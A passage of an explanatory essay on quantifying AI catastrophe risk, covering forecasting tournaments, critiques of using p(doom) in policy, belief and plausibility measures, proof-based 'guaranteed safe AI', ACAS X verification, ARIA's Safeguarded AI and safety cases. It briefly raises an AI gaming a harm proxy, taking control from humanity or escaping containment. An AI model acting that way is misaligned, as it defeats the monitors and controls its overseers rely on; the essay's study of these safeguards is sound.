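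In 2025, when some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had come due, the institute checked which group had forecast better. The experts and the superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had no clear relation to how worried people were about the long term. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July.

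Narayanan and Kapoor had advised trusting the superforecasters more, if we trust anyone, because trained forecasters have usually been more accurate than specialists. The results on AI progress weaken that advice, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge what a powerful AI would do.

Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament, has also tested much longer-range forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with. Forecasts over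 decades can therefore have some value on some subjects. But Tetlock and his colleagues gave the forecasters a fair chance by choosing subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly.

### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no track record could reveal a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. They find that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better score than G under the logarithmic rule. This rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. (They count only powers of the 1% floor. With the constants included, the number is about two billion.)

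These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. F may simply get a harder set, and luck of this kind swamps the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, the luck cancels. Their scores then differ only on events whose true probability p is below the floor, e = 0.01. On such an event, F's expected advantage is

p × ln(p/e) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))

If we integrate this from 0 to e, we get F's average advantage per question over the whole contest, which is about e²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the advantage per question is also about e²/4. To have a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, F needs an expected lead of 1.645 standard deviations:

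N × e²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × e²/4)

N = 1.645² × 4/e² ≈ 108,000

So F needs about 110,000 shared questions. The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, needs about 80,000 by the same method, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for separate questions is around a trillion. No person will ever answer 80,000 questions, so their conclusion still holds for ordinary forecasting contests.

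But F and G disagree on only one in a hundred of those questions, so the rest don't help to tell them apart. If every question were about an event with a probability below 1%, the contest would need about 1,100 questions, which a large forecasting platform could perhaps manage. Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose that G gives a 1% chance to events that actually happen one time in a million. If none of 300 such events happens, that is evidence against G, because the chance of this would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, if 1% were right. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that such overestimation is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

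They also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages inflated forecasts. Because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, they say, a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the high end. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. For someone who holds one of the two boxes of balls and thinks 0.1% just as likely as 20%, the mean is 10%, which may look high to them but is the right number for a bet.

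Their objection about reference classes is much stronger. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because being good at forecasting elections is no evidence of being good at forecasting alien landings. Likewise, a perfect record of forecasting a thousand unlikely events, such as earthquakes and resignations, would hardly show that someone can judge the risk of extinction from AI.

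### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on these forecasts, but not to the forecasts as research or to companies using them. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to explain to everyone who would be worse off why the sacrifice is necessary. It can't do that by citing a guess, however carefully the guess was collected.

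They think no available method provides a better explanation. Researchers have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Models of computation in the brain do not cover loss of control. That leaves subjective estimates, which may be biased upwards because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

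They also worry that policymakers turn experts' precise numbers back into the vague fears that produced them. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which baffled the experts. Officials who do the arithmetic properly may be misled even more, because even a 1% risk to billions of lives has such a high expected loss that it seems to justify stopping AI development altogether.

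Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They see a use for forecasts that people can check, such as those of AI's effect on jobs.

### The replies

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that words hide disagreement. If two officials both call the risk "serious", one may mean 0.4% and the other 15%, and they would want very different policies. Khan's remark also supports this reply, because giving a number let the experts see that she meant something different by "optimism".

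A forecaster can also visibly revise a number when the evidence changes, as Carlsmith did. Breaking the estimate into premises helps people decide what to work on. Halving the probability of any one of Carlsmith's premises halves the total, so they can look for the one that is easiest to lower. Safety research might lower the third, and better defences the fifth.

However, people can come to trust a number merely because it is repeated. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that AI models gave a mean estimate of 10.2%, and that their answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers' did. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much the same texts. Estimates also rose with the models' price, from about 7% at the low end of the range to 13% at the high end.

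Another reply is that refusing to give a number does not avoid assuming one. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe. If we value the loss at $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's output and surely too low for extinction, the rule is worth its cost when

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $50 billion

that is, when the probability p exceeds 0.5%. The median AI expert in the tournament would support the rule, and the median superforecaster would narrowly oppose it. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if p were below 0.5%, whether or not anyone mentions a probability.

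Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may need a public justification before it restricts anyone, whatever the expected value. It is reasonable to require the government to make the case, but this principle doesn't determine how strong the case must be. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues, AI differs from better-understood technologies only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching the Space Shuttle Challenger, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on.

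*Big Bang, Low Bar* also addresses the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could justify almost anything, much as Pascal argued that even a slight chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny; a 1% chance of disaster would be enough to ground any airliner.

The simplest reply came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as the essay also claims, likely to increase the risk. And if policies should still make sense when the risk is negligible, they should also make sense when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they say, those who call for restrictions bear the burden of proof, but who bears that burden doesn't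 affect how large the risk is.

Another reader raised a problem for both sides. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, astronomers can calculate and compare the risk with and without intervention. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making it controllable anyway so they can sell it. A forecast of 3% already includes some guess about their efforts, and it may be unclear what that guess is.

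Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't ban anything merely because a survey produced a risk estimate of 3% or 5%. But their argument does not justify acting as if the risk were zero. A rule that costs little and removes much of the risk could be worthwhile at any of the tournament's median estimates.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting other measures alongside a single probability of catastrophe. Lohn wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. His example is a die with three faces hidden. Of the visible faces, one has a star and two are blank.

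- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. One face of six certainly has one, so belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two faces are certainly blank, so plausibility is 4/6.
- The probability of a star, judged from the visible faces, is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If we could see all six faces, all three numbers would be the same.

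For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide 100% among the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and what they do not know. The probability of a catastrophe is then C/(C + N), where C is the share for and N is the share against. He applies this to a study in which sceptics put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The following invented shares would produce those figures.

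| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but both groups see equally little evidence for a catastrophe. They disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. In the actual study, the groups probably disagreed about the evidence for it too. The concerned group saw it as evidence that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly.

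Combining experts' estimates is harder because the result depends on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst prefers. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, agree on its absence with 68%, and conflict with 29%. One standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 3/71, or 4.2%. Another counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

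Lohn calls this an important shortcoming, and concedes that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The extra questions would take almost no extra effort, and the answers would help distinguish experts who have good reasons to expect safety from those who have no idea. But this might not lead to the restraint that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Lohn expects that so much ignorance could produce alarmingly high plausibilities, which could push governments towards more aggressive action.

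## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a world model

Forecasters who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have to rely on judgement, because nobody has a model of what a powerful AI would do to the world. Some researchers want to build such a model, at least for the part of the world a given AI can affect, and use it to prove that the AI's actions are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of these plans.

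They do not think testing is enough. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. The evidence also goes out of date if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. And testers miss problems, as when they examined ChatGPT for months but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

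### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee in this sense needs three things:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification, which defines acceptable effects precisely enough for a computer to check.
- A verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

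In the general form from the first section, the specification decides which outcomes count as harm, so that h(x) = 1. The verifier then has to prove that

Σ p(x) · h(x) ≤ the accepted risk

A Monte Carlo simulation only estimates this sum, whereas a proof covers every case in the model, however rare.

Proofs about complicated systems are very hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will find them. A program of a few hundred lines could then check each proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy version, in which researchers extracted the method a neural network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into ordinary code and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

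Harm, unlike addition, has no exact definition. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what situation. Designers could choose a measurable proxy for harm, but an AI that is good at planning may find ways to keep the measurement low while still doing damage.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

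| Level | World model | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data | They can't |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can read | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect | See whether the system gives enough weight to models that scientists have published |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps written by AI | Have human experts audit all of them |
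| 4 | Models of real processes, tied to physics | Prove that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No model to check |

Level 5, like level 0, has no model, but unlike level 0 it does not need one. The proof about addition, for example, does not depend on anything outside the program, provided that the computer works.

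At level 4, a simplification is sound if it allows for everything the real system can do. A model that predicts only that a car will stop between 40 and 60 metres is crude, but it is sound if the car never stops outside that range. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this level to require immense computation. They also concede that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

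The check at level 2 shows that the AI has learned what scientists know, but neither it nor an audit at level 3 can reveal a cause that scientists have missed. One system can mix levels, with strict models of its own sensors and looser models of the people around it. A guarantee that depends on both is only as reliable as the looser models.

### Keeping aircraft apart

Mid-air collisions are a much narrower problem than general harm, and engineers have built a good model of them. They need one because collisions are so rare. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at one per 100 million flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a new safety system does at least as well, airlines would have to fly about 300 million hours with it and have no collision. U.S. airlines flew about 50,000 hours a day in 2006, so this would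 take them 16 years.

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002, a pilot flying over Überlingen in Germany instead followed a conflicting instruction from an air traffic controller, and the aircraft collided with another. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a successor, ACAS X, which treats the pilot's response as uncertain.

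To test such systems, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, used data from 130 radars to build a model of how aircraft meet. The model moves each simulated aircraft forward in small steps. The chance of each new rate of climb depends on the current rate, the altitude and the type of airspace, and is calculated by counting what recorded aircraft did. If aircraft in some situation kept climbing in 900 of 1,000 recorded steps, the model sets the chance of continuing to climb at 90%. For aircraft not under air traffic control, a model linking every variable to every other would have needed 7.7 million numbers, far more than the data could support, so they used a statistical test to choose a version with 9,296.

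ACAS X follows a table that a computer works out in advance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. It assigns a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert. Suppose these penalties are 1,000 and 5. If the chance of a near collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% with one, staying silent has an expected penalty of 20 and alerting has one of 5 + 1 = 6, so the system should warn the pilot. If the chance without an alert is only 0.4%, the expected penalty for staying silent is 4, so the system should not alert. The computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision, one step at a time, and takes about ten minutes to find the best action for every situation.

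Simulated encounters then give a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. TCAS left 8.96% of the risk of a near collision, and the 2012 prototype of ACAS X left 4.80%, which is 46% less. The article says in one place that ACAS X improves safety by 54%, but 54% is the share of TCAS's risk that remains. The engineers also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from radar recordings, which is a useful check because it does not rely on the encounter model.

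### What the ACAS X proof covers

A proof has to cover every possible encounter. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that the ACAS X table has at least half a trillion cases, too many to verify directly. Researchers therefore proved a theorem about safe regions, the positions from which a given instruction will keep the aircraft apart. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the theorem has the form "if the aircraft start in a safe region and certain other conditions hold, they never collide". *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took people hundreds of hours. The proof models each aircraft as a hockey puck and represents the encounter in two dimensions, viewed from the side.

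A simplified calculation shows what such a theorem depends on. Two aircraft are approaching each other at the same altitude, and one gets an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity. The aircraft reaches its full rate of climb 3.1 seconds later, after rising 39 feet. It then takes 2.4 seconds to rise the remaining 61 feet needed for a vertical separation of 100 feet. The instruction is therefore safe if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

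If the advisory comes 11 seconds before the two aircraft cross paths, the calculation proves that they will miss each other. But if the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond, the aircraft are only 36 feet apart vertically when they pass. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the pilot's response time was false. The 2021 work on ACAS X relaxed a related assumption by letting the two pilots make their decisions independently.

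The model also leaves out some kinds of flying. The 2008 encounter data exclude formation flights, military and other special-use airspace, and landings on closely spaced parallel runways. Most balloons, gliders and ultralights don't fly like the aircraft in the model. The designers of the 2012 prototype had not modelled parallel landings, and during such landings the prototype gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected to have to update the encounter model as drones and new kinds of jet changed the traffic. Engineers have since made versions of ACAS X for drones and helicopters and run billions of hours of simulated flight, according to MGHPCC's *ACAS X*.

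### A proof about the model

The software engineer Andrew Dickson thinks Dalrymple and colleagues promise far too much. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols, so its conclusions hold in the world only as far as the symbols match the world. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but their proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

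Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example an AI that decides whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation's starting state is just as hard to get. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of one-millionth of a human brain.

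A reader of Dickson's essay objected, partly correctly, that Dickson attacks a proposal nobody made, since Dalrymple and colleagues only want machines that cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences, and it seems feasible to prove that it always does so. But the paper also proposes a stricter system, which would reject anything that could be used to make a pathogen and keep the risk below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to this system, because a list of known pathogens can't do that for a new virus.

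Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing fault or a hidden back door. If the machine runs a chatbot on the internet, the buyer cannot inspect it at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification as one approach among several, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

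### Narrow tasks and rival models

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing, because they also have to assume that the future will resemble the test.

Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that an AI able to take control from humanity would have to make complicated plans that work, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But proving safety means ruling out every route to harm, whereas the AI only has to find one plan that works. An AI can also do damage by accident, without understanding the world well.

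The more practical replies limit what the proof has to cover. One is to give the AI a narrow task for a short time. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The table applies this to an AI that acts once a second.

| Chance that the model is wrong, per step | Safe for a minute | Safe for a day | Safe for a year |
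|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 92% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in a billion | Almost 100% | 99.99% | 97% |

These are minimums, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm. But the value of ε is an estimate, and for a new system probably a guess. Renewing the permission every day helps only if someone notices between renewals that the model is failing, because otherwise the 365 daily risks combine to the same yearly risk. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and hands control to a simpler backup system when they differ. The backup is needed because some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, can't just switch themselves off.

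An accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence, so the world model can contain a set of possible human actions without predicting which ones people will take. The verifier then has to show that the AI's action is safe for each of them.

Suppose that an AI may adjust a power grid only if the chance of a blackout is below one in 100,000. Three models of how customers will respond put the chance at one in a million, one in 200,000 and one in 1,000. An analyst who gives the third model a weight of 0.5%, and splits the rest equally, gets an average of about one in 125,000 and allows the adjustment. Under the stricter rule, the AI must leave the grid alone because the third model's estimate is above the limit.

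The stricter rule requires no weights, which is an advantage if nobody can justify them. But each pessimistic model added to the set further restricts the AI, and eventually it may have nothing useful left that it is allowed to do. The rule also protects people only if at least one model in the set is close to the truth. If the AI or its users can do things that nobody could list in advance, all the models may be wrong.

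### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, has run since mid-2024. The original plan was for AI to control important systems through a "gatekeeper" that allows an action only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that success would persuade people that powerful AI should always operate this way. Nine teams began work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one of them planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid.

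In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, though existing projects could finish. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the changes to the speed of AI progress. Nora Ammann has since become director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and its call for teams to build verified software, or to try to break it, closed on 1 July 2026.

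In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency no longer expects developers to keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper cannot restrain anyone who uses a similar AI without one.

ARIA has moved towards computer systems, which are the easiest to model because people designed them to follow exact rules, though it did not say that modelling the world had proved too hard. The method has a good record on computer systems. An operating-system core called seL4, which its developers had proved correct, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. Even here the model can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into verified systems through physical weaknesses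 in the hardware.

The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend its methods to energy, medical devices and science. For models of the climate or the economy, she suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness. This is more realistic, but a consistent model can still be wrong.

### Borrowing the engineers' methods

A more modest approach is to estimate the risk from an AI as engineers estimate the risk from a reactor, without claiming a proof. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) provides a procedure for this. Assessors go through an AI's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm, working both forwards and backwards as engineers do with event trees and fault trees. They then rate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, mostly by judgement, and write down their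 evidence.

Cyberattacks are a better subject for calculation because criminals already carry them out. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks that use AI. The basic calculation is

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 5 attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, for a total of $40 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 7.5 per group and the success rate to 6%, the annual damage rises to $90 million. At a success rate of 8%, it rises to $120 million.

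Analysts can measure an AI's performance on standard hacking tests, and incident reports give some idea of how often attacks happened before AI and what they cost. Nobody has measured how much a given test score helps a real criminal. Barrett and colleagues estimated this by asking experts, who revised their answers after discussion, and AI models playing the part of experts. The AI models may add little, since such models tend to agree with one another, as they did on the risk of catastrophe.

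These numbers are much less certain than those for a reactor. But attacks happen every year, so analysts can compare the forecasts with new incidents and correct them, which they can't do with the probability of human extinction. The calculation covers only the listed kinds of attack, so a low total does not show that the AI is safe.

Both a proof and a risk estimate can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before they start frontier training runs, the ones that produce the most capable AI. Some arguments cannot be made in the usual way that early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for AI, cites a template based on inability, in which the developer argues that the AI lacks the skill to do serious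 damage in cyberattacks. Before training, there is no AI to test, so the developer has to forecast its abilities or show that it could not escape containment. In several tests in 2026, developers wrongly assumed that their AI agents were isolated from outside systems. A proof that those tests were safe would probably have made the same assumption.
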